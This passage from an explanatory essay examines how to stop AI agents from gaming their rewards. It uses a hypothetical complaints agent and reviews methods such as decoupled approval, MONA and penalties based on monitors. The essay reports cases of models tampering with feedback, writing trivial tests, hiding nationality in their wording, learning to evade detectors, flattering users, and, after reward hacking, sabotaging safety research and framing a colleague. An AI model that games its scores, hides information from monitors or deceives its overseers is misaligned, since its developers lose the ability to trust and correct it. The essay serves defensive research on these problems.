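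Hudson proves that the decision-maker gets her preferred action in every equilibrium, and that among symmetric scoring rules only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities. This assumption matters because a forecaster that knows more than its rival could still gain by steering the shop towards the question where it has the biggest advantage in knowledge.

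The experiments are encouraging but small. Hudson trained models to forecast eight outcomes for each of eight actions, in a world generated by a random neural network. Without competition, the models got better at predicting the outcomes of whichever action the decision-maker took but worse at predicting outcomes across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Competition prevented this and also removed manipulation that models had already learned, fastest when the two rivals made different forecasts. The forecasts differed because Hudson randomly switched off parts of one model, which gives some evidence that the method can tolerate modest disagreement.

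**Forecasts nobody reads.** *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposed a different solution. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a rule that the developer never trains on an answer a human supervisor has seen. For example, after the system has made its forecasts, the developer could pick one in every 20 at random, seal those until the events are over, and score only those.

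If the run has a 50 percent chance when nobody reads the forecast, a sealed forecast of 1 has an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast. The system has no reason to exaggerate in the published forecasts either, because it doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be scored. This works however much influence a published forecast has, and for any number of outcomes, but only if the file stays sealed and the forecaster has no other way of affecting the event. Readers also go without one forecast in 20, and the ones they receive predict what would happen if nobody read them. That is fine for next month's rainfall, but publishing a forecast of a bank run may make it wrong.

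### Decoupled approval

An agent's actions affect the world, but a developer can still avoid basing its training reward on what happens afterward. Uesato and colleagues use *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its likely later consequences. Training uses only this rating for each action and doesn't add later rewards.

Approval by itself leaves a problem, because an action can corrupt its own rating. The simplest protection is to have the supervisor rate every action before the agent takes it, but the agent would have to wait each time. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait:

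1. The agent observes its situation.
2. It draws two actions independently from the same set of probabilities. It will carry out one and only ask about the other.
3. It carries out the first action, which may tamper with the ratings.
4. The supervisor rates the second action, and the agent receives that rating, possibly corrupted.
5. Training makes the second action more or less likely, according to the rating.

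Suppose the complaints agent can either solve a problem, which its supervisor would rate 3, or edit the rating software, which she would rate 1. An edit adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. In ordinary training, solving earns 3 and editing earns 11, so editing becomes more common. Under decoupled approval, suppose the agent at first chooses each action half the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 50 percent chance that it has just edited the software. The average ratings are therefore

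- solving: 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8
- editing: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6

The corruption raises both averages by 5 and leaves the true difference of 2 intact, so training favours solving the problem.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that tampering affects the ratings of all actions equally. Suppose instead that the agent sends the supervisor a message that persuades her to rate such messages 10 points higher but doesn't change how she rates anything else. If the agent starts out sending the message half the time, she rates the message 1 + 5 = 6 on average, against 3 for solving the problem, and training makes the message more common. If the agent starts at 10 percent, the message averages only 1 + 1 = 2, and training makes it rarer. The tipping point is 20 percent. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and concede that the assumption is too strong for many real situations. They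 suspect that the method can still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions to begin with, as in the 10 percent case, but leave the proof to later work.

The method was tested in a simulated three-dimensional room where an agent collects apples. The simulator stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing them. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the reward the agent truly earned from apples.

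| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on a reward the agent can't touch | 6% | 14.8 |

The 6 percent in the last row, the ideal case, presumably comes from accidental bumps, since that agent gained nothing by moving the blocks. Decoupled approval matched that figure, though its return was about 7 percent lower. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. Agents trained on approval of their own actions moved the blocks when they came across them but did not seek them out. Decoupling prevented much of this remaining tampering, and with a second learning method it cut tampering from 26 to 12 percent.

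The detector's failure shows a risk of relying on penalties. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent trained without it. But an agent trained against it learned to nudge the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46 percent of episodes.

The supervisor in these experiments was a program that could already do the task. A human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never took, without seeing what they would have led to. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, so a developer would need a program that learns to imitate human ratings. The agent might then find mistakes in that program.

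### MONA

An agent can use a refund to corrupt today's rating, or a voucher to set up a better rating next month. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, deals with the second problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step on the rewards of that step and all later ones:

r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …

If a voucher in step 1 raises a customer's rating in step 3, training makes the voucher more common, even if nobody understands why it worked. MONA goes through the work differently:

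1. The developer divides the task into steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate.
2. The agent takes a step.
3. The overseer, who may be a person or a program, estimates how useful the step will be later, without seeing what actually follows.
4. Training rewards the step with its immediate result plus the overseer's estimate, and with nothing that happens afterwards.

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive at any step to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

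Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings and gave both the same ratings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured score rose, but its code did badly on separate, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better code. The set-up is somewhat artificial, because the model was already too good at such problems and the researchers had to tell it at the start to behave like a bad programmer.

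In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Another model penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that doubt to reject the English applicant. It was hardly ever penalized. Its accuracy collapsed when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application. The same change did not affect the MONA model, which did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.

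In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way still hid it. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass hidden information to itself, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes this.

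The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces this contrast and begins to test overseers that learn their ratings.

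What the overseer knows is critical. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model finish the job and basing the overseer's approval on the result. The hidden signals came back, because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the copy. The researchers warn that using a prediction market as the overseer would be risky for the same reason. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly expect the loan decision to score well, and bid up the approval for a step that the developer would have rejected.

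MONA also gives up some performance. An agent trained this way will usually earn less measured reward, almost by definition, and it won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts but proved brilliant. In January 2025, they advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking. That advice depends on good monitoring, so a developer whose detector misses many known cases has a reason to use MONA sooner.

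MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognized each test and printed the expected answer. Smaller steps make this cheating easier to spot but require more ratings.

### When to use this instead of the insider rules

The main advantage of removing the gain is that the developer doesn't first have to find every way the agent could influence its score. An agent can get round a rule that makes it return reward by switching to conduct the rule doesn't cover, as managers did after clawbacks. If the complaints agent's reward no longer depends on customers' ratings, it can't increase that reward by raising ratings with well-timed vouchers, selective surveys, pleas for five stars or tricks that nobody has thought of.

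An agent rewarded for the overseer's approval instead of for outcomes gains from impressing the overseer. It could write persuasive reasons for each refund or slant the case notes, so the overseer should see the customer's original messages, as should a supervisor who approves exceptions. Decoupled approval helps if the agent can corrupt all the ratings at once, but persuasion usually favours a particular action, which breaks the method's assumption.

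Not rewarding an agent for outcomes it can influence suits work where it should have no influence on them. A forecaster should not cause the bank runs it predicts, and a program that calculates a financial benchmark should not hold contracts that depend on it. The approach also suits decisions that an informed person can judge beforehand, such as whether to refund a customer for a broken kettle. The insider rules take less work where a program can check the facts and the developer has already found the main ways the agent can influence its score, because nobody has to rate each action.

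A developer can't avoid rewarding an agent on outcomes it can influence when influencing those outcomes is the task. Kalshi can ban a candidate from betting without stopping his campaign, but Kolt's money-making agent has no separate activity like betting to give up. An overseer could approve the agent's business decisions one at a time, but the agent would then learn to do what the overseer thinks is profitable. A developer who already knew what was profitable would need the agent less.

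Outcomes also show when an overseer is wrong. If she wrongly believes that apologies satisfy customers better than replacements do, an agent trained on her approval will apologize, and its reward won't show the mistake. She can study past results to improve her judgement, as long as she doesn't use them to rate the actions that produced them. Even then, the agent's influence over results can slowly affect what she approves. If high ratings followed past vouchers, she may start approving vouchers without checking what the customers were rating.

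A developer can combine the two approaches in one agent. The complaints agent could earn reward when a complaint isn't reopened within a month, since solving the problem is its job and the customer can reopen the case herself. For refunds, vouchers and case notes, which are more ambiguous, an overseer who has not seen the ratings would set its reward.

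## Applying the rules in training and checking whether they work

If a developer still rewards an agent for outcomes the agent can influence, each rule has to take effect through the score used in training. An insider who owes a short-swing profit settles the matter by paying it to the company, but an agent's developer has to choose a new score for the attempt. Depending on that score, training may discourage the conduct, have no effect on it or continue to encourage it.

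### Taking back a reward in a training update

Suppose the complaints agent makes five attempts at the same complaint in a simulation that scores customer satisfaction from 0 to 1. In one attempt it sends an undeserved voucher just before the survey and scores 0.9. The others score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The average is 0.6, so the voucher attempt has an advantage of +0.3. If a program finds the voucher before the training step, the developer can set that attempt's score to zero, replace it with a counterfactual score (an estimate of what the attempt would have scored without the voucher, here 0.5) or drop the attempt.

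| Treatment of the 0.9 | Group average | Advantage: voucher attempt | Advantage: 0.6 attempt | Advantage: each 0.5 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Set it to zero | 0.42 | −0.42 | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Replace it with 0.5 | 0.52 | −0.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Drop the attempt | 0.525 | No update | +0.075 | −0.025 |

If the developer leaves the voucher attempt's score alone, the honest attempts are penalized too, because the voucher raises the average they are compared with. Setting the score to zero is a punishment, because it pushes the agent away from the voucher harder than the original score pushed towards it. It also lowers the average, so the three mediocre attempts score above it. The counterfactual score comes closest to disgorgement, because it gives the voucher attempt the same score as the three ordinary ones.

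These figures assume that the program finds the voucher. If it finds 80 percent of such vouchers and misses the rest at random, the average advantage of sending one is

- set to zero: 0.8 × (−0.42) + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ −0.28
- replaced with 0.5: 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 0.30 ≈ +0.04
- dropped: 0.2 × 0.30 = +0.06

Training would therefore still make vouchers more common under the two milder treatments, though more slowly than with no rule. In this example, the counterfactual score discourages vouchers only if the program catches more than about 94 percent of them. Dropping attempts never discourages vouchers, and training stops encouraging them only if the program catches every one.

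Setting the score to zero suits conduct that is never honest and leaves a clear record, such as editing the program that averages the ratings. A counterfactual score suits refunds, which customers often deserve and which the developer can compare with similar cases. Dropping the attempt makes sense when nobody can estimate what it would have scored, as with ratings from the Christmas sale.

Even when the estimate is right, training on the counterfactual score can reinforce sending the voucher. If the agent also handled the complaint unusually well, the estimate might be 0.7, which gives the attempt an advantage of +0.14, and training then reinforces everything in the attempt. This effect averages out over many attempts only if the agent is no more likely to send vouchers when it is also doing good work.

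Some training programs also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes the versions with and without this step. The division turns the −0.02 in the table into −0.5 and the +0.08 into +2, because the corrected scores are close together and so have a small standard deviation. A developer who wants a mild correction should leave this step out, as the experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) do.

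Researchers have proposed similar treatments for cases where no program can look up a voucher. *IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into a legitimate part and a hacking part. A developer can then train on the legitimate part alone, subtract a multiple of the hacking part, cap the hacking part, or filter out responses that depend on it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to estimate how much an attempt resembles a shortcut, and reduces the attempt's advantage accordingly. It gives no bonus to attempts that look unusually innocent, since that would reward the model for appearing innocent.

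### Holding rewards back or restoring an earlier version

Once the +0.3 reward has changed the weights, the updated model produces the next attempts, and those change the weights again. After two weeks, many updates depend partly on the first one. Entering −0.3 then would change a different set of weights and wouldn't undo the updates made in between. The developer therefore has to withhold the reward until the rule's window has closed, or keep saved copies of the model and return to one from before the problem.

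OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please users, including by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. The company began restoring the earlier version three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

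The complaints agent's customer ratings carry the same risk. Restoring an earlier version of the model removes the bad behavior, along with anything useful the model has learned since. Someone also has to notice the problem first. OpenAI's users noticed the flattery within days, but customers who receive needless refunds have little reason to report them.

Holding rewards back delays learning and makes the training data stale. The standard calculation assumes that the current model made the attempts it learns from. If the developer updates the model while rewards are being held back, the attempts that earned those rewards come from an older version.

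Engineers have studied stale data because many training systems generate attempts and update the model at the same time. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing older data slowed early learning. In *GAC* (2026), established methods scored 4 to 5 percentage points lower with data 16 updates old than with fresh data, and ordinary training collapsed at 32 updates. A corrected method almost closed the gap at 16 updates, scoring 53.7 percent against 53.8. *COPC* (2026) reports a correction that still improved results with data 64 updates old.

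Very short delays seem harmless. *DORA* (2026) found that attempts one update old succeeded 55.6 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for fresh ones, but the gap disappeared among problems of similar difficulty. Harder problems take longer to answer, so attempts at them are more likely to be out of date by the time they finish.

For the complaints agent, the number of updates during the wait matters. With a 14-day window and one update a day, the data would be 14 updates old, plus a few more for the time customers take to reply, which is within the range these studies tested. With an update every hour, the data would be at least 336 updates old, far outside that range. The developer could instead leave the model unchanged for two weeks and then train on all the data at once, but would then update the agent only 26 times a year.

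Holding back is more worthwhile the more often the developer would otherwise have to restore an old version. If waiting loses 5 percent of each month's progress and a restoration loses a whole month's, waiting loses less progress overall when restorations would happen more than once in 20 months. Keeping saved copies makes sense either way, because some conduct will come to light after the window closes.

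A third option is to forecast what the agent would learn from an experience before training on it. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) make two copies of the agent and train one with the new experience and the other without it. They score both copies using the agent's current estimate of reward, and discard the experience if including it lowers the score. Across seven simulated tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues also found that comparing the agent before and after a single training step did not reliably prevent hacking, so the forecast has to cover more than one step.

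Each check requires two short training runs and a set of simulated trials. The agent also needs some early experience without hacking, so that its estimate of reward starts out sound. The tasks used small grid worlds and simulated robots, and a large language model would require much more computation.

Decoupled approval and MONA avoid most of the wait because they reward an action on a supervisor's judgement, without later results.

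### The complaints agent under each insider rule

The numbers in this comparison are invented, but they put the three rules on the same footing. Suppose that without any rule, influence raises the agent's average rating by 0.40 points on the five-point scale:

- 0.20 from undeserved refunds and vouchers during the survey week
- 0.10 from undeserved refunds and vouchers in the two weeks before it
- 0.10 from begging for high ratings and slanting case notes

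Suppose also that a fifth of whatever gain a rule removes comes back through more begging and slanting. Then

influence remaining = 0.40 − 0.8 × gain covered × share removed

| | Reward return | Blackout with approval | Preset plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain the rule covers | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Share it finds or removes | 90% | 95% | 60% |
| Influence remaining | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Good work lost, in rating points | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

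The reward-return rule has a 14-day window and replaces affected ratings with counterfactual scores. It also applies to deserved refunds when nobody recorded the fault, so the agent learns less from a small amount of good work.

During the survey-week blackout, the agent needs approval to give refunds and vouchers. The approver stops nearly all the undeserved ones, but the rule doesn't affect those the agent gave earlier. Some customers also wait longer for money the shop owes them.

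Under the preset plan, the developer chooses the survey date after the agent files the plan, so the agent can't time vouchers to the survey. If a voucher's effect fades like the refund's in the blackout example, a voucher sent the day before the survey adds about 1.1 points, while one sent at a random moment in a four-week cycle adds about 0.4 by the next survey. The 60 percent figure comes from this difference. The plan loses the most good work because it handles unforeseen problems badly.

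Reward return works best here, but only because the program finds 90 percent of cases. If it found fewer than about 63 percent, the blackout would leave less influence. Even at 90 percent, an undeserved refund that raises a rating by 1.2 points still gains the agent 0.12 points on average, so training would slowly make such refunds more common. By the earlier deterrence calculation, the developer needs to take back the 1.2 points plus about 0.13 more in each case the program finds.

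Begging and slanted notes account for about 0.15 of the 0.18 points that remain under reward return, so a second rule about refunds could remove at most about 0.03. The developer would do better to have an overseer who hasn't seen the ratings judge the agent's messages and notes.

### Experiments on correcting reward hacking

Nobody appears to have tested these three rules on an AI agent, but researchers have compared penalizing attempts with dropping them. In *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 report, they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems. The model could earn the reward by solving the problems or by replacing the function that ran the tests. Without any correction, the trained model cheated on 79 percent of the evaluation problems.

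The researchers then used a detector that was always right. A penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer cut cheating to about zero, and dropping the flagged attempts cut it to 0.9 percent. Both treatments also produced models that programmed better than those trained with the loophole closed, which surprised the researchers.

Cheating rose slowly in some runs even though the researchers dropped every successful cheat. The model sometimes replaced the tests but also solved the problem correctly. Those attempts kept their reward, so the model learned to replace tests more often. The complaints agent could similarly learn to send vouchers from cases where the voucher made no difference to the rating, and a rule that removes only the profit from influence doesn't prevent this.

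When the researchers made the detector less accurate, penalizing flagged attempts still prevented more cheating than dropping them, but it hurt the model's programming more. Penalties on correct solutions probably discouraged good habits along with bad ones. Cheating rose above 20 percent in four of the runs that dropped attempts and in one that used penalties. In failed penalty runs, undetected cheats could keep the average reward for cheating above the overall average, which is consistent with the deterrence arithmetic.

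That study trained each version only three times. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained each version ten times, for twice as many steps, and got less encouraging results. With simple penalties based on realistic detectors, most runs still ended in cheating. Artificial detectors that made random errors worked at least as well, though they were no more accurate. When such a detector was right 90 percent of the time, a cheat earned an average of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. These averages hold if the errors are random, but a real detector's errors have patterns that a model can learn, so penalizing what a monitor detects can teach the model to conceal its conduct.

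Wong and colleagues also varied the form and size of the correction. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the cheating. With the heaviest penalty, which was graded by how suspicious each attempt looked, 40 percent of runs broke down and the model gave only wrong answers. Without a detector, the model cheated in every run on the hard problems, but in only 60 percent of runs when the researchers mixed in easier ones.

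Wong and colleagues had more success in a simulated medical chat, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. This behavior fell to the level of a model trained without the loophole when they used more sensitive detectors and easier cases, and also either used a stronger judge or dropped flagged responses instead of penalizing them. But they conclude that no method fully removed reward hacking without some loss of performance.

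Corrections can also shift a problem instead of removing it. In experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalizing detectable kinds of cheating left models with a high rate of undetectable ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a system that earned separate points for good habits and for correct answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy on a separate set of problems fell, and changing how much each habit counted only moved the problem elsewhere. The fix was to award points for habits only when the answer was correct. A developer could similarly count the complaints agent's ratings only if the customer doesn't have to reopen the complaint.

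A rule can also change during training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically read samples of attempts and write new penalties for bad habits the reward seemed to encourage. In clinical counselling and creative writing, this let training continue longer before quality declined.

Some methods reduce cheating without changing the rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes one that limits how far training can change a model's interpretation of the instructions, while still letting its answers change. Across three tasks, this method kept cheating below 3 percent, compared with up to 100 percent in ordinary training. If the result holds for larger agents, a developer might need fewer rules about specific kinds of conduct.

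### When one bad habit spreads

A model that learns to cheat on its score may also start to behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic reported this in a November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the study's main result was that models which learned to hack their rewards on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to share their developers' aims.

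*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to hack, but it is less likely to generalize from hacking to other misconduct.

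Other researchers have only partly reproduced these findings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports that open models learned to hack consistently but did not become consistently misaligned. The worst results came from a test in which a trading assistant could gain more trading power by framing a human colleague for breaking securities rules. One model framed the colleague in 65 percent of trials but gave misaligned answers in only 2.5 to 5.5 percent of cases on the other tests.

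Jose and Stastny trained another open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. Hacking made the model more misaligned, and inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that never hacked. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the prompts. Anthropic cautions that effective prompts are hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens them.

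Jose and Stastny also tried giving a model the same message beforehand, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models not trained on the documents. So if an agent says it accepts a rule, that is weak evidence of how training under the rule will affect it.

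If hacking can spread in this way, holding rewards back becomes more valuable, because removing the vouchers later may leave other effects behind. The inoculation results also suggest that how a developer presents a reward-return rule may matter. A developer could follow Section 16(b), which leaves the trading lawful, and tell the agent that its score is being adjusted, without calling its behavior misconduct. Nobody appears to have tested whether this limits the spread.

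### Giving the auditor a reason to inspect

A developer may use a second AI model to look for misconduct, and training will shape that model too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when an agent and its auditor both respond to rewards. The agent gains from misconduct but earns less if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each catch and loses some reward for every inspection and every false alarm.

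At the balance point, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. The auditor inspects just often enough to cancel the agent's gain from misconduct, and the agent misbehaves just often enough to make inspection worthwhile:

inspection rate = extra gain from misconduct ÷ (reward if not caught − reward if caught)

honest share = (reward for a catch − cost of inspecting) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm)

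Suppose the agent gains 1 point from misconduct and loses 4 if caught. The auditor then inspects 25 percent of the work. If the auditor gains 9 points for a catch and loses 1 for each inspection and another 1 for each false alarm, the honest share is 8 ÷ 10, or 80 percent. Raising the agent's penalty from 4 to 10 gives the auditor less reason to inspect, so the inspection rate falls to 10 percent and the honest share stays at 80 percent. To raise the honest share to 90 percent, the developer could increase the auditor's reward for a catch from 9 to 19.

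This differs from the earlier deterrence arithmetic, which assumed a fixed chance of detection. Because agents in training don't simply settle at the balance point, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards as training goes on. In an experiment with two programming models, this reduced the share of wrong answers from 62 to 29 percent, while fixed rewards left it near 60 percent, though they trained each version only once. On new problems, the model trained with adjusted rewards also gave fewer wrong answers, but it declined to answer more often and solved fewer problems than a model trained with a simple fixed reward.

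A developer can avoid part of the problem by fixing the inspection rate and choosing cases at random, so that the auditor can't decide to inspect fewer cases. Planting known violations among the auditor's cases would also help. With the numbers above, inspecting is worthwhile once violations make up a fifth of the cases, even if the developer planted all of them.

Random inspections can be rare and still give the right incentive on average. If an undeserved refund gains the agent 1.2 points and the auditor checks one refund in ten, the developer can take back 12 points each time the auditor finds an undeserved one. The average penalty is still 1.2 points, but its standard deviation is 3.6 points on a five-point scale, so a few unlucky attempts would dominate training. Checking half of the refunds and taking back 2.4 points each time reduces the standard deviation to 1.2.

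*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies such random checks to agents that compete for attention by stating how relevant their own work is. The system also charges each agent the difference between what the other agents would have received without its report and what they actually received. With an ordinary accuracy score, 75 percent of agents exaggerated enough to change who was selected, compared with less than 1 percent under the new system. These agents could look up the expected payoff of every possible report, so agents that can't might respond less well.

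### Checks borrowed from finance

The finance studies compared insiders' conduct on either side of a rule's limits, and a developer can do the same with an agent.

**Clustering outside the window.** Cziraki and Gider found that insiders often completed their trades just after the six-month limit. For the complaints agent, suppose an auditor counts 40 undeserved benefits on days 10 to 14 before a survey answer and 90 on days 15 to 19. If each benefit were equally likely to fall in either period, the expected count for each would be 65, with a standard deviation of 5.7, so 90 is more than four standard deviations above the expected count. The auditor should also check the same day ranges in data from before the rule began, in case benefits already peaked on days 15 to 19.

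**Growth in uncovered channels.** After companies adopted clawbacks, managers relied less on accounting estimates and more on real transactions to manage reported earnings. The auditor should therefore track refunds, begging, failures to escalate and favours through other agents. An independent survey of customers the agent can't identify can reveal channels missing from the list. The developer must not use the survey to train the model or choose between versions of it, or the survey will become another score for the agent to influence.

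White studied trades exempt from Section 16(b), and Kim and colleagues compared planned sales with unplanned ones. A developer can create a better comparison by training separate copies of the agent with and without the rule. Exempting some of a single agent's customers from the rule wouldn't work, because what the agent learned from them would affect how it treated everyone. *Steering RL Training* also included a version trained with the loophole closed, which shows how well the agent could have done without exploiting it.

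Several copies of each kind are needed because training runs vary a lot. If a rule fails in 30 percent of runs, three runs will show no failures about 34 percent of the time (0.7³). With ten runs, that chance falls to about 3 percent.

Strict rules can deter innocent activity. Strict trading blackouts can make executives refuse share-based pay, and a strict refund rule can make an agent refuse refunds that customers deserve. To test for this, the auditor can give the agent complaints where the shop clearly owes money and record how often the agent pays and how long it takes. A person should also review a sample of the cases the rule caught to see how many were honest.

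The developer should decide before training which results would lead it to drop the rule. For the complaints agent, it might choose the following:

- Total influence, measured against the independent survey and the cost of refunds, falls by less than 0.05 points compared with copies trained without the rule.
- The agent pays at least 5 percent fewer of the refunds that customers deserve, and a narrower trigger doesn't fix this.
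- The number of cases the program detects falls, while independent audits find as much misconduct as before or more.

The third result is the most serious because it suggests that training is selecting for conduct the program can't detect. The developer should stop training, restore a version from before the rule, and stop using the program's findings to set rewards.

Clustering alone is a reason to change the window rather than drop the rule, which may still be preventing other misconduct. If total influence has fallen, the developer can lengthen the window or vary it at random and repeat the comparison. If every version of the rule only moves the influence elsewhere, the developer should stop rewarding the agent based on ratings of those decisions.
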